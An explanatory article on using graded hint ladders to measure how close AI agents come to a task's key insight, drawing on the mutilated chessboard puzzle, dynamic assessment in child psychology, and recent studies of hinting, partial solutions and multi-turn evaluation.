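# Graded hints and their timing as a measure of how close an AI agent came to a key insight

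## Why evaluators reveal a key insight in steps

A hint ladder is a fixed series of hints about one key insight, ordered from weakest to strongest. Evaluators use hint ladders on tasks that an AI agent fails, to estimate how close the agent came to succeeding. An agent that succeeds after a vague hint was probably closer than one that succeeds only after the evaluator spells out the insight. Psychologists developed the method decades ago to test children, and many of the objections they met also apply to testing AI agents.

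An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. An agent evaluation gives the agent a task, a working environment and a limit on time or computation, then checks the outcome. The check is often all or nothing, such as whether repaired software passes its tests or whether a proof is valid. Evaluators usually repeat the attempt several times and report the share that succeeded.

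That share is a poor summary when the task has a crux, meaning an insight or step that the agent needs to complete the task and at which most failed attempts stop. The work before and after the crux may be routine. An agent that does all the routine work but misses the crux scores zero, the same as an agent that never understood the task. If each agent fails ten attempts, their scores are still identical.

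### The mutilated chessboard

A puzzle that Max Black published in 1946 illustrates the problem. A chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, which leaves 62. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the board?

Someone who starts laying dominoes makes quick progress. The six undamaged rows take four dominoes each, and the two damaged rows, with seven squares each, take three. Within a minute, 30 dominoes are on the board, with one bare square at the top and one at the bottom. One domino remains, but the bare squares are too far apart for it to cover both. So the solver shifts dominoes to bring the gaps together, starts again from the middle, works inwards in a spiral, then tries a four-by-four board and finds that it fails too. These are reasonable things to try, and they can fill hours and yield careful notes and true observations about small boards.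 But the solver still has no answer, because failing to find a covering does not prove that none exists.

Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Each domino covers one white square and one black square, so together they would cover 31 of each. The removed corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

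The hard step is deciding to count colours, which have no obvious bearing on how dominoes fit together. After that, the rest takes a minute. Partial credit for covered squares would not show an evaluator how close a solver came to this step, because the first layout would score 60 out of 62, or 97 per cent, whether the solver was about to find the colour argument or would never have found it.

Machines can get lost in the same way. In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a hard test for programs that prove theorems, and wrote it out in formal logic. Logicians later showed that resolution, a standard method of automated proof, needs exponentially more steps on McCarthy's version as the board grows. A program can make an enormous number of valid deductions without getting closer to a proof.

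The puzzle would be useless as a test of a current AI agent, because it appears in many books and a model can recall the answer. An agent with a computer could also run a standard matching algorithm, which quickly shows that no covering exists and doesn't require thinking about colours. There are also other proofs, such as Shmuel Winograd's, which counts the vertical dominoes that cross from each row to the next. The first row has seven squares, and the dominoes lying flat in it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must reach down into the second row. They leave an odd number of that row's eight squares to fill, so an odd number must also reach down into the third row, and the same holds for all seven pairs of neighbouring rows. Seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same argument along the columns gives an odd number of horizontal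 ones. The total must therefore be even, but a covering needs 31 dominoes. A crux therefore belongs to a particular route to the solution, and an evaluator who knew only the colour argument might think a solver halfway through Winograd's proof was lost.

### What "close" can mean

An agent may be close to the crux because it lacks only a little information. A hint ladder measures this kind of closeness. A hint is information about the solution that the evaluator gives the agent, and each level of the ladder is a rung. Rung 0 is no hint, and the top rung states the crux, leaving only the execution to the agent. The agent's distance to the crux is the amount of help it needs to complete the task at a stated rate, such as in half of its attempts.

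"Close" can also mean that the agent succeeds, but rarely. A low unaided success rate, the share of attempts that succeed at rung 0, is hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts will see only failures about 82 per cent of the time, while a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, 20 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 14 per cent.

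People also call an agent close when they expect it to succeed after a modest improvement, such as a little more training, better tools, a larger budget or the next release. This is a forecast about a system that does not exist yet, so tests of the current agent do not measure it directly.

An agent can be close to the insight in one of these three senses and far from it in another. One agent might never think of colours in a thousand unaided attempts at the chessboard problem, yet finish the proof every time someone mentions them. It lacks only one word of information, but its unaided success rate is close to zero. Another might try ideas more or less at random and hit on colours once in 200 attempts, but a mild hint would do little for it because it would go on trying ideas at random. A third, whose attempts break off for lack of working memory, may fail today even with the top-rung hint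 and need no help after the next release.

The difference matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. The developer would naturally cite a series of failed attempts as evidence. But if the model lacks only one idea, a user who has that idea can supply it, and together they can do what neither could alone. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a patient attacker needs only money and a way to tell success from failure. If a modest improvement would let the model succeed, the argument may hold for the model as tested but fail within months, or sooner if outsiders can train the model further or give it better tools. Reporting only that the model scored zero doesn't address any of these cases.

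### Graduated prompts

In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky raised a similar complaint about how children were tested. Two children who fail the same problems alone may differ a great deal in what they can do with help. He used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what children can solve alone and what they can solve with an adult or a more capable classmate. Performance with help was supposed to indicate what a child was about to learn, while solo performance reflects what the child has already learned.

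Tests built on this idea include help in the procedure. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, distinguish two uses of these tests. Dynamic testing uses help to improve the measurement, while dynamic assessment focuses mainly on the teaching that follows. Hint ladders for AI agents closely resemble dynamic testing.

The closest precedent is the graduated prompts technique of the American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown. *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment* (Poehner, 2008) describes how the examiner gives hints from a fixed menu whenever a child has difficulty with a problem, beginning with the most general and ending with the correct answer. The score is the number of hints the child needs to reach a set standard. Campione and Brown then added new problems, still offering hints, to see how far the learning transferred. "Near transfer" problems combined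 the same principles in new ways, "far transfer" problems also required a related new rule, and a last set was harder still. A child's profile therefore recorded both how quickly the child learned and how far they could extend that learning.

Poehner also gives the wording of a ladder of hints from the Leipzig Learning Test, which the German psychologist Jürgen Guthke and colleagues developed. The test taker sees rows of geometric figures paired with words from an invented language and has to complete the pattern. After the first wrong answer, the examiner says only that it is wrong and asks the person to think again. After the second, the examiner suggests thinking about which rows matter most. After the third, the examiner names rows three and four, and after the fourth, directs attention to differences in the positions of the figures and the words. Finally, the examiner gives the answer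 and explains it. In one variant, the examiner also asks for the rule behind every correct answer, to catch lucky guesses.

All such scoring assumes that the less explicit the help a learner needs, the closer the learner is to managing alone. Qin and van Compernolle (2021) state this assumption openly in *Computerized dynamic assessment of implicature comprehension in L2 Chinese*, and they built it into an online test of indirect meaning for 67 American university students of Chinese. All the students scored better with prompts, but the amount of improvement varied widely, which shows that prompts separate people whom a test without prompts would group together. Only a later test could show whether the students who needed less help were also the first to manage without it.

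*Differences in Need for Instruction* (Bosma, Stevenson and Resing, 2017) describes a study that used several ladders of prompts at once. The participants were 120 second-graders, eight years old on average, from 23 schools in the Netherlands. All had scored in the lowest fifth on a national mathematics test. They had to place rods in a wooden block with 25 holes of different depths so that the tops of the rods formed a level, rising or falling line. They could measure the holes as often as they liked but were to insert as few rods as possible. Between a first and a last test, one group received training with prompts, while a control group had ordinary lessons.

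The researchers wrote six series of prompts, each for one kind of difficulty, such as not using the measuring stick, measuring carelessly or choosing a rod without planning its height. The planning series had seven levels, from a request to look again carefully to the tester showing the required length on the stick. The number of prompts that children needed varied from one series to another, and Bosma and colleagues could sort the children into four profiles of need. A single total would have hidden these differences, because a child who needed five prompts to measure would get the same score as a child who needed five to plan. This is a reason to use a separate ladder of hints for each crux in a task that has more than one.

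How much help improves performance also depends on the task. In the brain-imaging study *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence*, 23 learners of English answered reading questions at two levels of difficulty, with and without prompts. Prompts raised the average score from 45 to 47 on the easier test and from 30 to 41 on the harder one. As the learners went on, the prompts they needed became less explicit on the easier test and more explicit on the harder one. The same people thus seemed barely responsive to help on one test and very responsive on the other. An agent's distance to the crux likewise describes its performance on one task, and an evaluator can't assume it will be the same on another.

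### Objections to dynamic tests

*Dynamic Testing*, Hahm's slides on Elena Grigorenko and Robert Sternberg's 1998 review, includes several of the standard objections. One is that some hints help far more than others, so the difference between needing three hints and needing two may not equal the difference between two and one. This is a sound objection to adding and averaging hint numbers, but a weaker one to simply ranking people who were given the same sequence of hints.

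Another objection is that much of the improvement in such tests comes from having a second try at the same kind of task. Guthke's first hint, for example, is a request to think again, which tells the child only that the answer was wrong. A child who then succeeds may have needed only another attempt. Researchers can address this objection with a control group that takes the test twice without the training, as Bosma and colleagues did. Without such a comparison, a score at a low rung mixes the effects of the hint and of trying again.

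Hahm reports that dynamic tests in general did not predict school achievement better than ordinary tests, but that graduated prompts predicted it well. Elliott and colleagues argue that part of the problem is judging these tests by how well they predict. They imagine a struggling pupil, Olivia, whose dynamic test reveals untapped potential. If nothing changes at school, she will go on struggling and the prediction will fail, however good the test was. Similarly, whether an AI agent that needed one small hint will soon need none depends on what its developer does next, which a hint ladder does not measure.

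Elliott and colleagues are more critical of the claim that dynamic assessment helps teachers. After several decades, the evidence for it still came mainly from case studies, and they cite a review of 50 studies in which few attempts to train children's underlying thinking skills had proved effective. Defenders reply that schools will treat all failing children alike unless someone looks closely at why each child fails. An evaluator who only wants a measurement doesn't need to settle this dispute.

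Followers of Vygotsky object to the fixed script itself. Poehner compares counting hints to measuring how fast a train runs along finished track, whereas Vygotsky wanted to help the learner lay new track. Poehner also argues that a tester who must read out prepared hints cannot respond to a difficulty that nobody foresaw. The psychologist Budoff, an early developer of dynamic tests, took the opposing view that when testers improvise, it becomes hard to separate their contribution from what the pupil understands. Poehner has the better case for teaching, but Budoff has the better case for comparing one agent with another or with its own successor, even though scripted hints can miss the point at which an agent is stuck.

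Veerbeek and Vogelaar (2025), in *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs*, note that many people blame the limited use of dynamic tests on the time and labour these tests seem to demand, and explore a shorter version that keeps only the training stage. Qin and van Compernolle had a computer give the prompts, so no examiner had to be present. With AI agents, the examiner's time matters less, though long attempts can be expensive to run. Evaluators can also restart an agent from the same point with no memory of the hint it has just received, which testers cannot do with children.

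## Dividing the insight into hints of increasing strength

To write a hint ladder, an evaluator works backwards from a known solution. The evaluator first states the crux in one sentence. If that sentence needs several parts joined by "and then", the task probably has more than one crux and needs more than one ladder. The evaluator then lists everything an agent has to notice, choose and infer to reach the crux. Each rung reveals one more item from this list and repeats the items from the rungs below it, so an agent on a higher rung never has less information than one on a lower rung.

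The evaluator also has to choose which solution the hints lead to, since most problems have several. In an early experiment on insight, Maier (1931) asked people to join two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. People could lengthen one of the cords or pull it in with a pole, but Maier was interested in a different solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it near the middle. People who had missed this solution and were ready to give up after at least ten minutes of work got a numbered series of hints. For the first hint, the experimenter walked about the room without speaking and set the cord moving in passing. People who had already joined the cords in other ways still got these hints, because the hints led only to the pendulum solution.

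### A ladder for the chessboard

The crux of the colour proof is that a domino always covers one white and one black square, so the solver should compare how many squares of each colour are left. To get there, a solver has to notice that all dominoes share some property wherever they lie, and that this property concerns colour. The solver then has to choose to count squares instead of laying more dominoes. What remains is to infer that a covering needs equal numbers of each colour and that the damaged board doesn't have them. Five rungs can release these pieces in order:

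1. Look for something that every domino has in common, wherever it lies on the board.
2. Look at the colours of the two squares under a domino.
3. Every domino covers one white square and one black square.
4. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, compare the number of white squares left on the board with the number of black squares.
5. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 white and 31 black squares. The missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists.

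At rung 5, the agent only has to write up the proof. Colour first appears at rung 2, so an agent that fails at rung 1 but succeeds at rung 2 was missing little more than that word. The step from rung 2 to rung 3 seems tiny for anyone who can see a chessboard, because neighbouring squares visibly differ in colour, but it may be larger for an agent that represents the board as a grid of coordinates and has to work out the colours.

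The first four rungs don't reveal that a covering is impossible. This information is valuable because an agent that has it will not spend hours trying new layouts. The evaluator can include it in the task, by asking for a proof of impossibility, or give it a separate rung. If a hint about colours also reveals it, a success on that rung could be due to either piece of information.

Rung 2 doesn't help an agent that is following Winograd's proof instead, and it might lead the agent to abandon a working proof. The evaluator should therefore accept any valid proof and note which route the agent took.

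### Hints graded by content

The chessboard ladder moves from a general idea to a concrete argument. Most published ladders of this kind for language models come from work on training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A common method compares the attempts at one problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Hints can produce a few successes on such problems.

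Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, this chance is about 8 per cent when p is 1 per cent and over 99 per cent when p is 50 per cent. The best hint for training is therefore one that brings the success rate close to half. Evenly spaced hint levels matter much less for training than for measurement.

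Their ladder has three levels above no hint. The model in training writes the hints from a reference solution. The minimal hint points to the key concept or approach. The medium hint gives more direction on the method or intermediate steps. The detailed hint gives substantial guidance but leaves the solver to finish. Each level has to build on the previous one, and none may reveal the final answer.

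In one of their examples, the task is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. The crux is to subtract nine times the smaller number from the larger, which removes b and leaves −56. So b + 7 must divide 56, and since b + 7 is greater than 16, it must be 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

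The minimal hint for this problem suggests writing both numbers in terms of b and restating the condition in terms of a simple linear expression. The medium hint adds that b + 7 must also divide any combination of the two expressions in which b cancels. The detailed hint sets out the subtraction and advises the solver to list the divisors, which reveals the key insight and leaves only routine work.

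In *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report*, the Keye Team (2025) used five levels of hints and published success rates for each. Keye-VL-1.5 is an 8-billion-parameter model for text, images and video, developed by the Chinese video company Kuaishou. To give the model only as much information as it needed to solve a problem, the team raised the hint level during training until the model answered correctly. In a separate test on about 8,000 problems, the model attempted each problem four times independently under each condition.

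| Hint | Content | Average correct attempts out of 4 | Success rate | Problems with no correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Problem only | 1.62 | 40.5% | 25.6% |
| Level 1 | Core concept, or key feature of the image, without any method or formula | 2.53 | 63.3% | 13.4% |
| Level 2 | A possible strategy, such as treating cases separately | 2.66 | 66.5% | 12.3% |
| Level 3 | The theorem, formula or tool needed | 2.70 | 67.5% | 10.1% |
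| Level 4 | The first concrete step | 2.87 | 71.8% | 9.0% |
| Level 5 | The complete solution | 3.96 | 99.0% | 0.2% |

Level 1 adds about 23 percentage points and level 5 adds 27, while the three levels between them add less than 9 altogether. Extra attempts can't explain the gain at level 1, because the model had four attempts under every condition. Perhaps the model often knew the right method but had not seen which feature of the problem called for it. Many level 1 hints may also have given away more than they should have.

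The averages also hide large differences between problems. If every problem had the same 63 per cent chance of success at level 1, the model would fail all four attempts on fewer than 2 per cent of them. It failed all four on 13 per cent, so the same level of hint was evidently enough for some problems and almost useless for others.

The lowest level of hint can also differ in kind from the others. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels. The writer of the level 1 hint sees the problem and a failed attempt but not the solution. Level 2 compares the failed attempt with the solution, level 3 gives a strategy, level 4 gives detailed guidance and level 5 paraphrases the whole solution. Feedback on a failed attempt is useful in training, but it varies with the attempt, so two agents that both succeed at level 1 may have received quite different help, which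 makes them hard to compare. Some cybersecurity tests avoid this by grading hints by how much they disclose about the target.

### Revealing a share of a solution

Instead of writing hints, an evaluator can show the agent part of a finished solution. Agrawal and colleagues also built a series of hints this way, showing the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the solution's characters, cut back to the end of a word. A program can do this at no cost and produce the same hints every time.

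The drawback is that the crux can fall anywhere in the text. The colour proof given after the puzzle earlier, which begins "Thirty-one dominoes cannot cover", has 51 words. Its first fifth only restates the problem, though the word "cannot" gives away the answer. The second fifth ends with "Each domino covers one white square and one", which is practically the whole crux, so the remaining three rungs would add almost nothing. A longer proof that opened with definitions might not reveal the crux until the fourth rung, and the same agent would then seem much further from the insight.

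van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, compared two ways of revealing a share of a solution. One shows the opening of the text, and the other shows the whole text with a random selection of words blanked out. They increased the visible share in steps of a tenth and reworded the solutions so that the final answer never appeared. One set of tests used Delphi, a series of models that differ in how much computation went into their training, on school-level arithmetic word problems.

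When the models saw the opening of the solution, accuracy changed little until most of the text was visible. When they saw scattered words instead, accuracy rose steadily as more were shown. Without help, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored close to zero. With half the words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7 per cent. This is probably because random blanks leave traces of every step, whereas showing only the opening hides the later steps completely. Whatever the reason, success with half the solution visible means something different on each ladder.

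### Continuing another model's reasoning

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) used partial solutions to find out whether a model can build on reasoning that is not its own. They tested 15 openly available models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They inserted text from elsewhere into that chain.

For their guidability test, Li and Goyal had each model try 1,507 mathematics questions eight times each, and kept the questions that it solved at most once. The five best models solved too many to leave a useful sample, so ten models took the test. Three stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, supplied the guidance. The tested model received the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of a stronger model's reasoning as the start of its own, and had to continue to an answer.

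The guidance helped little on the questions that all ten models had solved at most once. The models' scores, averaged over the four guidance lengths, ranged from 3.0 to 9.2 per cent. Longer guidance helped somewhat. The score of the best model, R1-Qwen-32B, rose from 4.1 per cent with the shortest guidance to 14.2 per cent with the longest.

Each model also took the test on all the questions that it had itself solved at most once, regardless of how the other models had done. These scores were higher, between 19.7 and 35.0 per cent, but they are easy to overrate. Eight tries don't reliably exclude questions that a model can sometimes solve. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a question on each try will solve it at most once in eight tries about half the time. Also, because Li and Goyal cut the guidance by length, an average of 18.6 per cent of the guiding texts already contained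 the correct answer, compared with an average score of 26.7 per cent.

The models did not always use the correct answers they were given. With the longest guidance, 46.2 per cent of the texts for R1-Qwen-1.5B contained the correct answer, but the model got only 43.0 per cent right, so it must have seen some correct answers and still reasoned its way to wrong ones.

Seven models tested on programming questions did better, scoring between 20.9 and 47.3 per cent on the questions that were hard for all of them. To see how much the models' own reasoning contributed, Li and Goyal cut it off right after the guidance and made the models answer at once. On the questions that were hard for DeepScaleR-1.5B, that model scored 36.7 per cent this way and 37.3 per cent when it could continue reasoning. Nearly all of its success therefore came from the content of the guidance.

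Li and Goyal's conclusion that the models cannot genuinely continue from the guidance is too strong for some of the models. With the longest guidance, three of the seven models did at least as well when they answered immediately, but the other four did slightly better when they kept reasoning. With the shortest guidance, OpenThinker3-1.5B scored 29.4 per cent with further reasoning and 10.4 per cent without it. It clearly did more than copy from the guidance, although some of that difference may reflect questions it could occasionally solve alone.

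The low mathematics scores could also mean that text in an unfamiliar style confuses the models. Li and Goyal tested this by adding guidance to questions that each model had solved in all eight unaided tries, and every model still scored at least 98 per cent. The inserted text is therefore not harmful in itself, but the models may still be unable to use it, because a model that can already solve a question can ignore the guidance.

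A companion test measures recoverability, a model's ability to get back to the original problem after misleading text interrupts its reasoning. Li and Goyal took questions that a model could solve and inserted into its reasoning a passage it had written about a different question. On 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved every time, the models recovered in 74.9 per cent of cases on average. AM-Thinking-32B recovered in only 33.4 per cent, despite having the best average on the ordinary mathematics tests, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models on those tests, recovered in 98.4 per cent.

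Interruptions at the very start did the most damage. R1-Qwen-32B recovered from 21.0 per cent of them, against 70.5 per cent when the interruption came a fifth of the way through. When Li and Goyal kept the model's own first paragraph, which usually restates the question, recovery rose from 21.0 to 74.5 per cent. Models differ widely in how they handle foreign text in their reasoning, and skill at solving problems does not predict the difference. An evaluator who inserts hints into the reasoning is partly measuring this trait. Hints placed next to the question, as in the Keye Team's test, at least avoid interrupting the reasoning.

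### How the size of the steps affects the result

A ladder can only place an agent between two rungs. Suppose an evaluator uses only rungs 3 and 5 of the chessboard ladder. An agent that needs only the word "colour" and one that needs to be told that every domino covers both colours will both first succeed at rung 3. If the next version of an agent improves from needing the second hint to needing only the first, its result will not change.

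The coarsest hint ladder has only two levels, no hints and all of them. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes this comparison for puzzles whose human authors had supplied hints. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55.3 per cent of 38 puzzles with the hints and 44.7 per cent without them, a difference of four puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 50.0 per cent of 40 puzzles with the hints and 35.0 per cent without them. For puzzles with two or more hints, the gaps were wider, at 23.5 and 26.3 percentage points respectively, but each model had fewer than 20 such puzzles. The hints probably helped, but the comparison can't show which ones did, or whether a weaker hint would have been enough.

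Finer steps require more attempts, because neighbouring hint levels produce similar success rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 55 per cent at the usual significance level, an evaluator needs about 390 attempts at each level. That is usually impractical for long agent tasks, so it makes sense to place the levels close together where the evaluator expects the crux to be, and further apart elsewhere.

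When a rung adds two facts at once, a success doesn't show which one the model needed. In the base-b example, Liao and colleagues describe a model that fails without hints because it misreads what "97" means in base b. The minimal hint reminds the model about the notation and also points towards a linear expression. If the model then succeeds, it may have needed only the reminder, which has nothing to do with the crux.

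Giving each fact as a separate hint does not always show which one a solver lacked, because the solver may need both. In *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, 168 people tried to turn five matchstick squares into four by moving three matchsticks. One hint concerned where to begin the search, and another was meant to help people see the problem differently. Given separately, the hints had little effect on how many people solved the puzzle.

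Suppose an agent needs facts A and B, and neither helps alone. If the hints give A first, all the improvement will appear when B is added, and vice versa. The hint at which the agent succeeds therefore depends on the order the evaluator chose and doesn't show which fact was harder to find. To find that out, the evaluator needs to test the agent under four conditions: with neither fact, with A alone, with B alone and with both.

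The steps between consecutive hints are not necessarily equal, as the Keye Team's results show. An evaluator can make an agent look further from the insight by splitting a low rung into three, since the agent then needs hint five instead of hint three. On some tasks, success even falls as hints grow. A result such as "succeeds at rung 3" is therefore meaningful only alongside the text of the rungs, and a change of wording can alter it.

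### The top rung as a control

An agent may fail on the lower rungs because it never finds the crux, or because it couldn't finish the task even with it. The top rung separates these cases. Suppose an agent has to write the chessboard proof in a formal language that a computer can check, and it fails on all five rungs. Rung 5 gave it the full colour argument, so it must be unable to formalise the argument or to use the help. Its failures on rungs 1 to 4 therefore don't show whether it would have thought of colours.

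Without a top rung, such an agent looks very far from the insight. Among the Delphi models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, those trained with less than 10^22 operations scored at most 12 per cent on the arithmetic problems even when they saw the whole worked solution except its final answer, so their failures with half a solution are almost no evidence of which step they were missing. Agrawal and colleagues report a less extreme case, in which the success rate on hard mathematics problems rose from 9.1 per cent with no part of the solution to 79.0 per cent with all of it. About a fifth of attempts failed even with the full solution, so it would be wrong to attribute every failure on the lower rungs to a missing idea.

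The strongest hint can also give away too much. The Keye Team's level 5 contains the complete solution, including the answer, so its 99 per cent success rate mainly shows that the model can copy. Level 4 gives only the first concrete step. No level states the whole key insight and leaves the rest to the model, so the 27-point jump between these levels combines failures to find the insight with failures to carry it out. A better final hint explains the key insight in full but withholds what the evaluator will check, such as the final number, the working code or the formal proof.

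If an agent fails even there, the evaluator needs one more test to tell whether it lacks the skill or cannot use the hint. The evaluator can set a task that needs the same execution but has no crux. For the chessboard, the agent could formalise another short counting argument that the task gives in full. If the agent succeeds, it has the necessary skill, and the evaluator should look at how it handled the hint.

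## Giving the hints in one attempt or in separate attempts

An evaluator can use a hint ladder in two ways. In an escalating run, the agent receives progressively stronger hints within a single attempt until it succeeds or the hints run out. In separate runs, each attempt starts afresh and includes only one hint from the ladder. The same agent can appear closer to the key insight under one procedure than under the other, because in an escalating run it may be helped by the extra time or held back by its own earlier mistakes.

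### The two procedures

In an escalating run on the chessboard ladder, the evaluator sets up the task once and gives the agent, say, 50 steps without a hint. A step is one action and its result. If the agent has not produced a valid proof by then, the evaluator adds the first hint to the conversation and allows another 50 steps, and so on up to rung 5. A fixed allowance is only one way to decide when to give the next hint. Every run uses the same tools, hint texts and allowance. The evaluator records the rung at which the agent succeeded and the number of steps it used on each rung. A run takes at most 300 steps, so ten runs take at most 3,000.

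For separate runs, the evaluator restores the starting state before every attempt, adds one hint or none to the task, and gives the agent the same tools and the full 300 steps. The evaluator then records the share of attempts that succeed at each hint level. Ten attempts at each of the six levels take up to 18,000 steps, six times as many as ten escalating runs, but the separate attempts can all run at once.

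Restoring the starting state requires more than resetting the source files. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a coding agent may also install packages, fill databases, change settings and start services, none of which a copy of the source files preserves. If an evaluator resets only those files, the next agent may start with a database that the last one repaired. Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine avoids this problem.

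Evaluators often also fix a random seed, a number that determines chance events in a simulated environment, such as what a shop has in stock. The seed rarely fixes the agent's own behaviour. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 60 edited conversations three times each, with the models' randomness setting at zero. Only 43 of the 60 were consistently better, consistently worse or consistently unchanged compared with the unedited conversation. So one attempt per rung is not enough, even from identical starting states.

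### Carry-over

When an agent gets increasingly strong hints in one attempt, its result after each hint depends on what happened after the earlier hints. Its earlier wrong work stays in its context, the text that the model reads before each action, and can lead it back to ideas that have already failed. When that happens, the agent seems further from the key insight than it is.

Other kinds of carry-over make the agent look closer to the insight than it was. Each new hint also reveals that the last approach failed, which helps an agent that thought it had finished. Later rungs also come with more total time. On the schedule above, an agent that succeeds at rung 4 has had more than 200 steps and might have succeeded by then without any hints.

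Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, measured how much extra turns help. Their benchmark, PAIR-Bench, contains 440 faulty Python programs from a programming contest site. A model first tries to repair the program without help. If the result fails any hidden tests, a second model writes a hint about one group of failures, and the first model tries again, for up to ten turns. The hints have six levels, from a symptom, such as output that is too large, to a direction for the repair. As a control, two models had the same number of turns without hints.

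| Model | Fixed at the first try | Fixed after extra turns without hints | Fixed after extra turns with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2% | 78.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.9% | 57.7% | 90.9% |

Extra turns alone produced 25 of Gemini's 42 points of improvement and 22 of Qwen's 55. Any run with escalating hints therefore needs the same control, in which the agent gets the same interruptions and time but no information about the crux.

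Sometimes an agent does damage that no later hint can fix. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of failed runs by coding agents, found that only 18 per cent ended soon after the error that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent carried on without making progress. If an agent in an escalating run overwrites a file it needs while working on rung 1, it will fail at the top rung too, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it could not have carried out the solution.

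### When information arrives in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, showed that models can do much worse when they receive the same information over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of task such as writing a function, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each instruction into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to get 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the numbers follow one message at a time.

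Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a list of pieces in a single message, and one piece per message with a reply from the model after each. The models kept 95 per cent of their original score when given the list, so splitting alone lost little. When the pieces came in separate messages, the score fell by an average of 39 per cent, even though the models could answer after every message and the conversation stopped at the first correct answer. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into only two pieces was enough to lower the score.

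Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good attempts at an instruction (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th). When the information came in pieces, the good attempts scored 16 per cent lower on average, and the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. If the same happens with hints, escalating runs will give noisier results than separate runs, so the evaluator will need more escalating runs.

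When an instruction is split across messages, repeating the earlier pieces with each new one helps only a little. GPT-4o scored 93.0 per cent with the whole instruction at once, 59.1 per cent with one piece per message, 65.3 per cent when each message also repeated all the earlier pieces, and 76.6 per cent when a final message restated everything. Repeating earlier hints with each new one is therefore unlikely to remove the drop in score caused by spreading hints over several messages.

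Nobody could solve the problem without these pieces, whereas an agent on a hint ladder has the complete task from the start. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models misread what the user wanted rather than losing any ability, and reports that rewriting the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the drop considerably. If this is right, the drop should be smaller in escalating runs, where the goal is clear throughout. No one seems to have tested this with a hint ladder.

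Newer models still show a drop. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models. The two newest, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lost 13.7 and 16.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the other three lost between 19.3 and 22.4. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on second follow-ups. But the automated judge had no access to the results of earlier tool calls, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused them.

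Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on 750 questions that require several facts, with a search system supplying documents. Splitting the questions across messages lowered scores by 11.7 per cent on average, but most of the loss in this study came from rewording the questions. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewriting a question as a list of pieces lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the list over several messages then raised them by 0.6, probably because each message set off a new search. Without a search system, rewriting lowered scores by 2.5 points and spreading lowered them by another 1.5. The effect also varied by model. With search, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.7.

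Training can shrink the effect as well. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training that included holding back an answer in the early turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on split instructions from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction to escalating runs. One model may lose a great deal and its successor almost nothing, so the successor would seem closer to the crux even if it were no better at finding it.

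### The agent's own mistakes

To test how much a model's own earlier replies contributed to its failures, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened on any second try. Repeating the word to match the length of the original replies worked just as well, so shorter context does not explain the improvement. Replacing the replies helped with calling software functions but hurt with writing code, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work.

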